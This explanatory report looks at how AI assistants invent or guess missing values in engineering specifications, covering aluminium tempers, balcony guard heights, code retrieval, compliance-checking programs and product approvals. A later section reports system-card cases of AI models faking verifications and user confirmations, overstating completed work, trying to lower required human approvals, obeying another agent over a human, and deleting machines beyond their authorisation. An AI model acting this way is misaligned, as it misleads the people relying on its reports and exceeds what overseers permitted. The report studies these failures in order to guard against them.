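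To improve accuracy, a check also has to supply the right value. Adding a check based on repeated answers raised detection of formation-energy errors to about 95% but did not improve accuracy. It flagged answers without giving the model a reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after another attempt. Asking the models to criticise their own answers raised formation-energy errors from 31% to 38%.

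Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of the formulas wrong, and the verifier corrected almost none of them because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters that the software could not read.

The methods catch different errors:

| Method | What it catches best | What it can miss | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | Guesses about obscure facts | A wrong value that the model always gives | Older in Venugopal and colleagues, newer in Polat and colleagues |
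| Source-tracked extraction | Missed materials and lost references | A real value from the wrong sample | o3-mini, older |
| HalluMat's detector | Unstable or contradictory answers | Consistent errors | LLaMA-2, much older |
| Database verification | Wrong values that a database covers | Claims the software can't read or look up | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and others, newer |

A database check can miss that the bracket's temper was never specified. Polat and colleagues wrote their prompts to state the relevant conditions, so their verifier had a definite material to look up. But if an assistant turns "6061" into "6061-T6" and adds a typical yield strength of 276 MPa, a lookup will confirm the number. Requiring all numbers to come from a tool has the same weakness if the model chooses the temper it sends to the tool.

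Source tracking could reveal the missing temper if it covered the temper as well as the strength. The assistant would have to find the words in the request that specify T6, and there are none. Wang and colleagues did not test their system on incomplete requests, and it still filled some blanks with another sample's data. Software would therefore also have to check that the recorded passage names the temper.

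## Missing building code requirements

An assistant completing the balcony specification needs a guard height, which can depend on where the building is, what kind of building it is and which edition of the code applies there. The request doesn't include any of these details. "42 inches, per the International Building Code" would look like a good answer because the clause exists and contains that number, but the height required for this building could be different.

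### One guard, several heights

Washington State's version of the International Building Code requires guards to be at least 42 inches (1,067 mm) high, with exceptions that also appear in the state fire code. The minimum is 36 inches in Group R-3 buildings, mostly houses and other small residential buildings, of up to three storeys. It is also 36 inches within individual dwellings in Group R-2, which includes apartment buildings, if the building has no more than three storeys and the dwellings have separate ways out. A private balcony on a three-storey apartment building may therefore need only a 36-inch guard, while the same balcony on a four-storey building needs a 42-inch one.

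Most houses come under a different code. ICC's *2024 International Residential Code* covers detached one- and two-family houses, and townhouses of up to three storeys. The Washington State Legislature's *Guards and window fall protection*, part of the state's version of the residential code, sets a minimum guard height of 36 inches for balconies. Local rules can also differ. In California, the City of Chula Vista's *Guardrails* requires 42-inch guardrails around porches and decks and refers to the state's residential code.

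England has no equivalent of the American split. Approved Document K, the government's guidance on protection from falling, gives 1,100 mm for external balconies.

| Where the balcony is | Minimum guard height |
|---|---|
| Washington, building code, general rule | 42 in (1,067 mm) |
| Washington, building code, exception for some dwellings | 36 in (914 mm) |
| Washington, residential code | 36 in (914 mm) |
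| Chula Vista, porches and decks | 42 in (1,067 mm) |
| England, Approved Document K | 1,100 mm |

The rules also differ on when a guard is necessary. Washington's residential code requires one where the drop is more than 30 inches (762 mm). According to Saint-Gobain Glass, a manufacturer that summarises the British and Irish rules, Approved Document K requires guarding in dwellings above a drop of 600 mm. A deck 700 mm above the ground would therefore need a guard in England but not in Washington. Approved Document K does not cover every case in England. HSE (2025), the British safety regulator, notes that Approved Document O, on overheating, has its own 1,100 mm minimum for some upper-floor windows.

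The height clause also depends on other clauses. The City of Lake Stevens' *2021 International Residential Code Section R312 Guards (Guardrails)* (2024), a handout for builders, refers readers to a table for the loads on a guard and to another section for glass. The table requires the top of the guard to withstand 200 pounds (890 newtons) in any direction. An assistant that retrieved only the height clause would miss this load, which determines how strong the bracket has to be.

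A wrong height also produces a wrong bracket. The bending moment at the base of a post is the force at the top multiplied by the height. A force of 890 newtons produces a moment of about 813 newton-metres for a 36-inch guard and 949 for a 42-inch one, which is 17% more. If the 170 MPa stress in the earlier strength check assumed a 36-inch guard, the stress at 42 inches would be about 198 MPa. Even the typical strength of T6 aluminium, 276 MPa, would be only 1.39 times that stress, below the 1.5 the project requires.

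A real clause from the wrong code can therefore do as much harm as an invented one, and it is harder to catch. Anyone who looks up an invented clause number will discover the error, but a reviewer who looks up the 42-inch clause will find it, with the correct dimension, and may not think to check whether that code applies to the building.

### Getting hold of the text

Retrieval can supply the right clause only if the document collection contains it, and copyright often keeps it out. The copyright notice in ICC's residential code lists retrieval systems among the uses that need permission. *Collaborative Exercise on IRC Section R321.1.1*, a post on a building officials' forum, mentions that the full 2024 edition is free to read on the publisher's website, but a firm still needs permission to copy the whole code into its search system. Other standards that building codes refer to, including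 many of ASTM's, are for sale.

Standards bodies have sued websites for posting standards that governments have incorporated into law. In 2023 a US federal appeals court held that it was fair use for Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group, to post such standards free of charge. In 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania declined to make UpCodes, a commercial site, take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit against it continued. Both cases were about publishing text for people to read, so it is less certain whether a firm may load the same text into an AI system.

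When the official text is unavailable, a search is more likely to return a summary of it. Jaspector's *IRC 2024 Guards*, a web page for homeowners and contractors, gives the 36-inch minimum but places it in section R312 of the 2024 code. Guards were in R312 in the 2021 code, but ICC's *2024 IRC Code and Commentary* puts them in R321. Humboldt County's *Guards and Window Fall Protection* also uses R321 for California's current residential code. An assistant that copied the summary would cite the wrong section even though it had a source.

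Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, found a similar problem with ASHRAE 90.1, a standard on energy use in buildings. They asked several models how much lighting power the 2022 edition allows for a 500-square-metre bank. The correct answer is 3,019 watts, but the models' answers also included 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts. The wrong answers often came from an appendix for rating a building's overall performance, whose values don't apply to an ordinary design. The researchers suspect that online examples mostly use the appendix. They also suggest that some correct answers came from parts of the standard that had leaked into public datasets.

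Building codes that are free online can still be hard for software to read. South Korea publishes its fire-safety law online, but about 2% of the provisions contain tables or formulas that appear only as images, and detailed annexes come as separate PDF files.

Models had trouble with tables even when people had typed them out. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all now old, on Chinese building codes and engineering practice. The models scored 54 to 84% on multiple-choice questions about ordinary code provisions, and 35 to 63% on questions drawn from tables in the codes. On questions that described a design and asked why it broke the code, they scored 8 to 52%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

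Liang and colleagues also found that a model could state a building's correct seismic grade when asked directly but consistently got it wrong when writing a full design proposal. An assistant that gives the correct guard height when asked may therefore still put the wrong height in a long specification.

### Leaving out the jurisdiction

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Hong Kong, measured what happens when a question doesn't name the place. It used 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions about the city's fire code. GPT-5 drafted questions, and two architects and a fire engineer checked and corrected them. One open question describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main door swings inwards and asks whether this is acceptable. It isn't, because doors serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

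The researchers tested 12 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. They asked the multiple-choice questions once with a prompt naming the Hong Kong code and once without it. Experts then rated some of the answers to the open questions.

| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, not named | Expert accuracy rating, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 90% | 83.75% | Not rated |
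| Gemini 3, with reasoning | 89.25% | 86% | 64 |
| Gemini 3, without | 88.5% | 85.75% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81.25% | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.75% | 58 |
| Qwen Plus | 79.5% | 81.75% | Not rated |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 73% | 57 |

Of the 14 set-ups, 12 did worse when the question didn't name the jurisdiction, one stayed the same and Qwen Plus improved. Most of the drops were only a few points, but the test probably understates the problem in practice. The correct Hong Kong answer was always among the options, so a model could recognise it without knowing which code applied, whereas a designer who asks for a guard height doesn't supply a list of options. The test also gave no credit for the best response to a question with no jurisdiction, which is to ask which jurisdiction applies.

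The expert ratings are averages on a scale, so a rating of 66 does not mean that 66% of the answers were right. An answer with invented content scored 30, one that left out critical information scored 60, and one that cited a real but irrelevant clause scored 80. The 80 is generous, because an irrelevant clause could make the balcony guard six inches too low, yet the answer would still score higher than one with an omission.

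Every model scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 79 for clarity and 66 for accuracy. Clear writing is thus a poor guide to whether an answer about a code is right. None of the four automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy ratings.

The experts often disagreed. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the ratings were too far apart, and agreement on the rest was only moderate. A few raters marked more harshly once they knew that an AI had written the text, which explains some of the disagreement. But the researchers also note that Hong Kong's Buildings Department may itself interpret a provision in different ways, which suggests that some of the gaps are in the code.

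The American guard rule requires guards on open-sided "walking surfaces" but does not clearly define the term, according to the forum post on section R321.1.1. The post describes a deck with a bench built along its edge. If the bench counts as a walking surface, a guard that is high enough above the deck may be too low above the seat. No search will settle whether the bench counts, so the assistant should report the ambiguity and leave the interpretation to the building department.

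### When the linked clause is missing

Retrieval often finds the clause that mentions a term but misses the clause that defines it. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchFireSafety, a benchmark that tests for this problem in South Korean fire-safety law. The law has four levels: an act, an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and technical standards. The upper levels state principles and leave details such as numerical limits to the lower ones.

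A floor counts as "windowless" if its usable openings total no more than one thirtieth of its floor area. A windowless floor may need sprinklers and other equipment. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of "floor area" from a decree under the Building Act, where the area extends to the centre lines of the walls. Someone who measured to the inner faces could misclassify the floor.

Chae and colleagues divided 131 laws and regulations into 4,467 passages and recorded which passages cite which. They also collected 876 questions that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's answers. The first ten passages returned by the better of two modern search methods included, on average, 54% of the passages a question needed, so an AI system that relies on such a search will normally be missing some of the relevant text.

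Following the citations helped a little. The researchers took the 15 best search results and gave a bonus to passages that those results cited. If S is a passage's original similarity score and B its citation bonus, the new score is

S + 0.3 × B × (1 − S).

With a bonus of 0.5, a passage scoring 0.2 rises to 0.32, while one scoring 0.9 rises only to 0.915. The formula mainly helps passages whose wording differs from the question's, as a definition's wording often does. The bonus is smaller for passages that many others cite, because those tend to be general. The share of necessary passages in the first ten rose from 54% to 55% for the better search method and from 49% to 53% for the other.

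To test abstention, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked passages. They removed questions that could be answered from the first passage alone or could not be answered even with both, which left 3,395. In the partial-context test, they gave a model only the first passage. One option was that the question could not be answered from the given information, and they instructed the model to choose this option if the answer wasn't in the passage. They counted any other choice as wrong.

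| Model | Answered with no passages | Answered with one of two passages (always wrong) | Correct with both passages | Abstained with both passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 28% | 85% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 46% | 86% | 4% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 84% | 48% | 82% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 49% | 79% | 6% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 96% | 57% | 84% | 5% |

Four of the five models answered about half of the questions they should have declined, even with an explicit instruction and a ready-made option to decline. GPT-4o did much better, but it also abstained more often than the others when it had all the information it needed. Ordinary accuracy tests would not show this difference, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were almost equally accurate when given both passages.

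Some of the answers marked wrong probably matched the law, since a model may have learned the missing passage in training, but the supplied text did not support them. All five models are now old, and newer ones may decline to answer more reliably.

Further training on legal text made two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, more accurate when they had no passages or both passages. But when they had only one passage and should have abstained, they did so less often. A firm that trains a model on building codes could get an assistant that knows more about them but also invents more requirements.

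*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) had earlier suggested that incomplete retrieval can be worse than none. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, answered wrongly about 10% of the time without any documents and 66% of the time with documents that lacked enough information for a definite answer. A page on the right topic seems to make a model more likely to answer, even if the page doesn't contain the answer.

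In the Korean study, by contrast, all five models answered less often with one passage than with none. However, only the prompts with passages included an instruction to answer from the text and decline if the answer was missing, which may explain the drop. The two studies are compatible if partial context encourages guessing and a clear instruction discourages it, but neither tested the two effects separately.

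Retrieval can also introduce errors by returning old editions of a code. South Korea split its national fire code into two sets of standards in 2022. According to Chae and colleagues, commercial search engines still often rank the superseded pages first because people have clicked on them for years, and models trained on older text often give the obsolete rules. The researchers avoided the problem by limiting their collection to the law in force on 30 April 2025. For an assistant in daily use, someone would need to keep the collection up to date.

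### Turning clauses into executable checks

Developers can turn the clause into a program once and run it on every design, instead of having a model read the clause each time. Wan and colleagues connected a model to COMcheck, a US government program with energy code rules built in. The model extracted the floor area, building type and code edition from the lighting question, and COMcheck calculated the allowance. The result was the correct 3,019 watts every time.

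COMcheck can check only the rules its developers have encoded. Like a materials database lookup, it also gives no warning if the AI model, not the user, chose an input such as the code edition.

Language models can also write the checking programs. These programs usually run on a building information model (BIM), a 3D file that stores each wall, door and slab with its properties. How a program handles a missing property depends on which results it is written to report.

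*Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) tested programs that a model wrote for 16 rules, using buildings the model had not seen. Each program had to list the elements that break the rule, so an empty list could mean either that everything complied or that the program couldn't find the data it needed.

Slab thickness was one of the simplest checks. The program for it worked perfectly on the training buildings but missed all three faulty slabs in the test buildings, because the file listed thickness under the German label "Dicke". Other programs failed because the files didn't record which doors belonged to which rooms.

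One of the 16 rules requires barriers at slab edges, much like the guard rule for the balcony. On the test buildings, the program found 43% of the elements that broke this rule, and only 21% of the elements it flagged were real violations. The F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.40 across all the rules. Fuchs and colleagues attribute many of the failures to crude geometry, missing relationships and inconsistent labels. Their reference answers came from a commercial checker, Solibri, so some of the errors may be differences in interpretation.

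Iversen and Huang tested a system with a similar weakness on 130 clauses of Norway's building regulations. A language model carries out the whole check, and Alnuzha and Bloch (2026) note in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* that the system doesn't distinguish insufficient data from non-compliance. A designer might then change a compliant building because a field was left blank.

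Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, give missing data a result of its own. Experts first write out the logic of a rule in plain language and label examples in a building model. AI agents then write a checking program, run it against the examples and revise it. The program gives each relevant element one of five results:

- PASS: the element complies.
- FAIL: it doesn't comply.
- ALERT: the building model lacks something the check needs, or contains an invalid value.
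- MANUAL_CHECK: a person has to decide.
- NA: the rule doesn't apply.

The published program for motorcycle parking spaces, for example, never fills in a likely value for missing information. Before comparing a space with the minimum of 1.2 by 2.5 metres, it looks up the building's address, the use of the space and whether the parking area is open or covered. If the use is blank, it returns ALERT with the message "BayUsage is missing". If the area is partly covered, it returns MANUAL_CHECK.

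ARCHER's scoring also penalises programs for skipping elements. It divides the number of elements on which the program and the experts agree by the number that either of them labelled. If the experts label four parking spaces and the program labels three correctly but skips the fourth, the score is 0.75. On ten test rules, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.976 and cost about $4.59 per rule, while the weakest of the four models averaged 0.556. These scores use the best version of the program from each run, so they may be somewhat inflated.

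| Method | What happens when the building model lacks a property |
|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved text | The model may notice, or may assume a value and answer |
| Fuchs and colleagues' programs | The result can look the same as compliance |
| Iversen and Huang's system | The result can look the same as non-compliance |
| ARCHER's programs | The result is ALERT, with the missing item named |

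Reliable reporting requires experts to write the logic and label the examples for every rule, work that Anand and colleagues leave out of their cost figures. Their system also treats each rule separately, so it does not follow the references between rules that the Korean questions and the guard clause depend on. Retrieval covers far more of a code with far less preparation. Wan and colleagues suggest combining the two, with retrieval for early advice and encoded rules for formal checks.

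An ARCHER-style program for the guard could require the jurisdiction, code edition, occupancy group and number of storeys before comparing any heights. The balcony request would then produce an ALERT listing all four. The motorcycle program already handles location this way. It applies only to one site, and returns NA for any other address and ALERT if the address is missing.

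## Missing approvals, and who may give them

Once the designer names the jurisdiction, the code edition and the type of building, anyone with the code can work out how high the balcony guard must be. But the assistant also wrote "anchor approved for use in concrete", which is true only if somebody entitled to approve the anchor has done so, and no calculation can establish that.

Dimensions, material properties and code requirements can be checked against the object or a published text. A caliper gives the diameter of an existing hole, a hardness test narrows down the temper of an aluminium plate, and the adopted code contains the required guard height. Inspecting an anchor may not show whether it is approved, because an approved anchor can be physically identical to an unapproved one, and its approval can lapse without any change to the anchor.

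### Five documents that people call approvals

| Document | Who issues it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permit | The building department | Permission to build the balcony in the submitted drawings | Later changes, and whether the crew follows the drawings |
| Product listing | A certification body | A named product's compliance with a stated standard | Whether the product suits this slab and this load |
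| Evaluation report | An evaluation service such as ICC-ES | Findings on how a product meets the code, with conditions of use | Acceptance by the building department |
| Test certificate | A laboratory or supplier | Measured results for a sample or batch | Other batches and other properties |
| Engineer's seal | A licensed engineer | That engineer's responsibility for the sealed document | The building department's decision, and any unsealed document |

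An AI assistant can misreport one kind of document as another by changing a single word. For example, it might write that an anchor was "approved" when a laboratory only tested it. The mistake is hard to spot because the document exists and has a real number and date.

None of the five proves that the crew installed the anchor properly. Max Mahdi Roozbahani, who teaches machine learning at Georgia Tech, argues that in construction, documents only stand in for what is physically on site. In his article, republished by CMAA, an American association of construction managers, he writes that the danger is greatest where later work hides the evidence, as with foundations and reinforcing steel.

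### Why a high probability is not enough

Suppose 98% of the anchors in a manufacturer's catalogue have a current evaluation report and the building department has always accepted them. An assistant that writes "approved" beside one of these anchors will nearly always be right. The case against letting it do so has four premises:

1. "Approved" reports a decision. It means that a body entitled to decide accepted a particular product or design for a particular use.
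2. The quality of the product does not settle whether the body made that decision. The manufacturer may never have submitted a perfectly sound anchor.
3. A probability drawn from similar products doesn't settle it either, because the figure would still be 98% if this anchor were one of the exceptions.
4. People who read "approved" in a specification assume that somebody has seen the decision, so they stop checking.

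It follows that an assistant with only a probability to go on should not write "approved", however high the probability is.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A lottery ticket may have a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but its owner still can't report before the draw that it lost. A register differs from a base rate because its contents depend on the decision. If the evaluation service had never issued a report for this anchor, a search of the register would find nothing, while the catalogue's 98% would hardly change.

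Registers also contain mistakes, but someone can trace and correct a wrong entry, and the body that keeps the register has to answer for it. Nobody has to answer for a prediction made from a base rate, though a very good prediction might be right more often than a badly kept register.

Small risks also add up across a specification. If it lists 40 products, each with an independent 98% chance of being approved, the chance that all 40 are approved is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. An assistant that wrote "approved" 40 times would probably make at least one false statement. As with the guessed temper, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed would still reward each guess.

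The prediction is still useful, because a note such as "Most anchors in this range have a report; I have not checked this one" helps a designer choose which product to look up first. The note gives the reader all the information the assistant has, so leaving out "approved" loses little.

### Hard cases

Suppose the anchor comes from the same factory as a listed one and follows the same drawings, but carries another company's brand. A listing normally names the company and the model, and the certification body may never have agreed to cover the second brand. The resemblance is worth reporting because it could support an application. Naser (2025), in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, cites section 104.11 of the 2018 International Building Code as an example of a provision that can allow other approaches if they are shown to be at least as safe. The designer could put the case to the building official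 under that section, since equivalence alone does not amount to approval.

An expired certificate for an anchor is evidence that the anchor was once approved. The assistant can write "listed until 31 March 2026" but not "listed". It shouldn't write "rejected" either, because whether anchors bought before that date remain acceptable depends on the scheme's rules and the building department.

A permit might allow the balcony on condition that an inspector watches the crew install the anchors. "Permit issued" is then true but leaves out the condition, which affects the work. Roozbahani gives a hypothetical example of such an omission. A soil report recommends a certain number of piles, and engineers increase it after further borings. When someone asks an AI assistant whether the foundation plan is compliant, it retrieves the older revision, omits a conditional statement and answers with a definite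 "Yes".

Meeting notes might contain the line "inspector happy with anchors". This is evidence of a remark, but the speaker may have had no power to approve anything. On a US federal contract, a site inspector's remark would not be enough, because "approval" normally means approval by the Contracting Officer. The assistant can quote the note, with its date and speaker, and add that it found no written decision.

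A reviewer who hasn't replied usually hasn't decided, but some laws and contracts treat an application as approved if the authority doesn't respond within a set period. An approval can then exist even if nobody looked at the anchor. Premise 1 must therefore be amended to require that the entitled body either made the decision or is bound by a rule that counts its silence as one. An assistant could infer such an approval only if it had the rule, the date of submission and proof that the authority received a complete application.

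### What the assistant may say about the anchor

The balcony request mentions an anchor but gives no manufacturer or model, so the assistant has nothing to look up yet. Once it has a model name, it can confirm on the ICC-ES website whether a current ICC-ES report exists. A manufacturer's brochure isn't sufficient evidence, because it can stay in circulation after the report has lapsed. If the search finds nothing, another evaluation service may still have reported on the anchor.

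If there is a report, someone has to compare its conditions with the design. Reports on concrete anchors commonly set limits on the concrete strength, the depth of the anchor and its distance from the edge of the slab. Edge distance probably matters here, since guard posts often stand close to the edge of a balcony.

| What the assistant has found | What it may write |
|---|---|
| No manufacturer or model | "Anchor not identified; no approval checked" |
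| No match on the ICC-ES website | "No current ICC-ES report found under this model name, searched 5 December" |
| A report whose conditions the design breaks | "Report requires 100 mm to the slab edge; drawing shows 60 mm" |
| A report whose conditions the design meets | "Covered by the attached ICC-ES report; building department's acceptance not seen" |
| The department's written acceptance | "Accepted by the building department, with the attached conditions" |

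(The distances are invented for illustration.)

Only the department's acceptance justifies the word "approved". Even then, the entry should name the department, because a contract may reserve the word for someone else.

### AI systems that reported checks nobody made

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI system inventing a building permit or a product approval. The best evidence comes from software work, where AI companies monitor their own models and publish some of the failures in system cards, the reports they release with new models.

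Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes two fabrications that closely resemble a false approval. In one, the model needed a file's published checksum, a short code that shows whether anybody has altered the file. It searched the web, failed to find the code, and reported a verification that had never happened. In the other, it invented a message in which the user confirmed a change to an experiment, and then made the change. Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic found potentially security-relevant fabrications like these in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs.

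Ordinary overstatement was far more common. Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model and grouped the problems it found:

| Problem | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

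Another copy of Claude identified the problems, so the counts depend on an AI's judgement. They also can't be compared directly with the 0.01%, because a session contains many outputs and the categories are broader.

In one of the 16 sessions, the model edited a program that produced revenue reports. It ran several checks on the program's structure but never ran the program, then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The program failed when the user ran it. A similar error in engineering would be for an assistant to confirm that every field in an anchor schedule contains text and then describe the anchors as checked.

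In another session, a software change needed two human approvals because an AI agent had written it. The model followed a note in its own memory files and tried to record the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one. A permission check blocked the attempt. The model was trying to lower the number of approvals required rather than invent one.

An AI agent can also mistake another agent's instruction for human approval. Anthropic describes an agent that treated a supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had noted that the human had told them not to. In Anthropic's broader behavioural tests, Mythos 5 was slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at resisting claims of permission that it could not verify. A user's statement that "the city has already approved this" is one such claim.

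OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has similar examples. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although OpenAI reports that the model knew it had not. The script had been given the known answer. In another case, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and removed working files. It treated permission for the named machines as permission for others, just as an assistant does when it applies one product's listing to a near-identical product that isn't listed.

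Newer models do this less. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test counts misleading statements about coding work, including false reports of completed actions and verification. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. The coding tasks were chosen to provoke dishonesty, so these rates would overstate the problem in normal use. In another test, the task would normally need a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra. This is much like asking an assistant to check an anchor while the register's website is down.

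A written rule about when to get permission also helped. OpenAI tested whether the models took unwanted actions in simulated workplace software, where the instructions were ambiguous and the permissions were complicated.

| Unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With a confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy, which told the model when it must pause for the user's approval, reduced the older model's rate by about four-fifths, almost as much as switching to the newer model did. These tests measure actions rather than statements, but they suggest an engineering firm shouldn't leave a model to infer who has to approve what.

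### Who is responsible when AI drafts the work

Many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design. The Institution of Structural Engineers asks firms that use AI for design whether they still meet that requirement, but does not answer the question. An AI system is not a person, so the answer presumably depends on what the engineer does with its draft. An engineer who can explain each value and produce its source is plainly still doing the design. It is much harder to say that an engineer is doing the design if they sign a specification without knowing which entries the model supplied.

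The Institution also gives advice that could help firms keep that competence. It suggests withholding AI design tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves, because giving graduates' tasks to AI may deskill the graduates. It also recommends having a way to report safety concerns, shut down unsafe tools and trace projects that may contain unnoticed earlier errors. A firm could trace the projects affected by an invented approval only if it had kept a record of what the tool wrote.

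Surveyors have more specific rules. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out requirements that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has imposed on its members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. The standard covers AI outputs that materially affect a surveying service, such as a summary a surveyor relies on in a report.

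For each such output, the member or firm must decide in writing whether it is reliable enough to use. The decision must list:

- the assumptions made
- the main concerns about reliability and the reason for each
- anything that could reduce those concerns
- their effect on the output as a whole, with a conclusion on whether it can reasonably serve its purpose.

A qualified, named surveyor who accepts responsibility for the output's use must prepare the decision or supervise its preparation. If the output isn't good enough, the client must be told in writing. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* explains that surveyors must use their judgement and take responsibility for the result, because the AI system cannot take responsibility.

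The rule makes signing riskier when a model has filled in a missing approval without flagging it, because the written decision should have listed that approval as an assumption. But surveyors can list only the assumptions they know about. If the model hasn't marked "approved" as a guess, even a conscientious surveyor may sign an incomplete list.

American engineers work under a more general duty. According to Naser, statutes in most US states hold engineers to the standard of a "reasonably prudent engineer" without prescribing which tools they use. He argues that engineers who use machine learning can meet this standard if they validate a model's outputs and deal with foreseeable risks, as they already do with established simulation software. He is arguing by analogy because case law on machine learning in engineering is still limited, and courts may not agree.

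Naser also discusses the Daubert standard, which US federal courts apply to expert evidence. It requires the evidence to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An engineer might defend a model's stress prediction by showing how well it matched physical tests. That defence would not work for an invented approval, because validating the model can't show whether the authority made a decision.

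### Whether reviewers notice

All of these rules rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. People often accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Good writing probably makes this worse. In the Hong Kong fire-code study, experts rated every model's answers higher for clarity than for accuracy.

In Anthropic's published cases, the wording of the false claims did not reveal the errors, but users caught them when they had something independent to compare the claims with. One user caught an error by running the revenue program. Another doubted a reported security flaw and asked for proof, and the log of the supposed test contained no activity. In a third case, the model blamed a software release for an alert. The user found this odd, and the timestamps showed that the alert had come first.

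Review was slower where the user had no such check. Before that mistake about the alert, the same model was monitoring the release and called it healthy after six minutes and again about an hour later. It was searching for one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type built up under different names.

These examples can't show how often reviewers miss an invention, because Anthropic chose them from problems it had already found. To measure that, researchers would have to plant false approvals in otherwise sound specifications and count how many the engineers catch.

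In a comparable experiment, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as a reviewer to look for particular behaviours in GPT-5.6 Sol's work. The reviewer saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or everything. Reviewers that saw the reasoning or everything did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. An engineer who receives a finished specification has the same disadvantage, because they cannot see the model's reasoning either.

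In tests with broken tools, Sol's reasoning often identified the failure and included a plan to disclose it, but its final answer then presented unverified work as complete. A reviewer that saw only the reasoning missed this. To catch a false claim of verification, a reviewer therefore needs both the claim and a record of what the model did.

Time is another limit. For firms that produce AI outputs in large numbers, Pullinger and Rowlands accept that a written decision on each one is generally unnecessary. The firm must instead examine random samples at regular intervals, though it remains accountable for every output. Suppose a share r of the outputs contains an invented approval and a reviewer recognises a share d of those inventions. The chance that a sample of n outputs exposes at least one is

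1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ.

If 2% of outputs contain an invention, the results are:

| Outputs sampled | Reviewer recognises every invention | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |

A sample of 20 would probably include no invented approvals, and the firm might conclude that its system was sound. If the sample did include one, the firm would learn only that it had a problem. The other invented approvals would stay in the documents until someone looked for them.

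Roozbahani considers the objection that AI is pointless if people have to verify everything it produces. He answers that it can take over repetitive work, such as summarising meetings and flagging missing attachments, which leaves engineers more time for checks. That is reasonable for approvals, because a specification contains far fewer of them than dimensions. The bracket has one anchor, and looking up its report takes a few minutes once somebody knows the anchor's model.

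## What an explicit gap report contains

The bracket specification is still incomplete. Engineers dealt with unfinished specifications long before AI, and their conventions cover most of what an assistant needs to report.

### How engineers record missing information

The simplest convention is to write "to be determined" (TBD) in place of the value. This shows that the blank is deliberate, but not who will fill it. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* advises projects to keep TBDs to a minimum, preferably by giving a best estimate marked "to be resolved" (TBR). Each TBR should come with the reason for the estimate, the action needed to remove the mark, the person responsible and a deadline. The project keeps a complete list of its TBDs and TBRs with the requirements, and confirms every assumption before putting the document under formal change control (baselining it).

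A TBR would suit the bracket's temper because T6 is a sensible estimate, but the anchor's approval has to stay TBD until somebody makes the decision.

One gap can also cause another. MSE's *Issues from Sys CoDR review of 2018*, a list of open items from a telescope project in Hawaii, gives two typical reasons why an entry is unconfirmed: an unfinished action from a design review, or a higher-level requirement that is itself unconfirmed. The bracket has the second problem, since the hole diameter depends on the bolt, which depends on the load.

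Designers often need to issue a drawing while part of it is unsettled. They can draw a cloud around that part and mark it "hold". The fabricator can work on everything else, but has to leave the clouded part alone until the designer issues a revision that lifts the hold.

A builder who finds a gap usually submits a request for information (RFI), a numbered question that cites the drawing and asks for a written answer. The US federal clause on discrepancies in drawings sets out much the same procedure. Teams that can't wait for an answer often keep an assumption register, which lists the values they assumed.

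| Convention | What it records | Who closes it |
|---|---|---|
| TBD | A value that nobody has settled | Whoever is responsible for the requirement |
| TBR | A best estimate, its reason, the next action and a deadline | The person named in the entry |
| Hold | The part of a drawing that nobody should build yet | The designer, by issuing a revision |
| RFI | A question and the documents it concerns | The designer or contract authority, in writing |
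| Assumption register | Assumed values, their reasons and the work that uses them | The person named to confirm each one |

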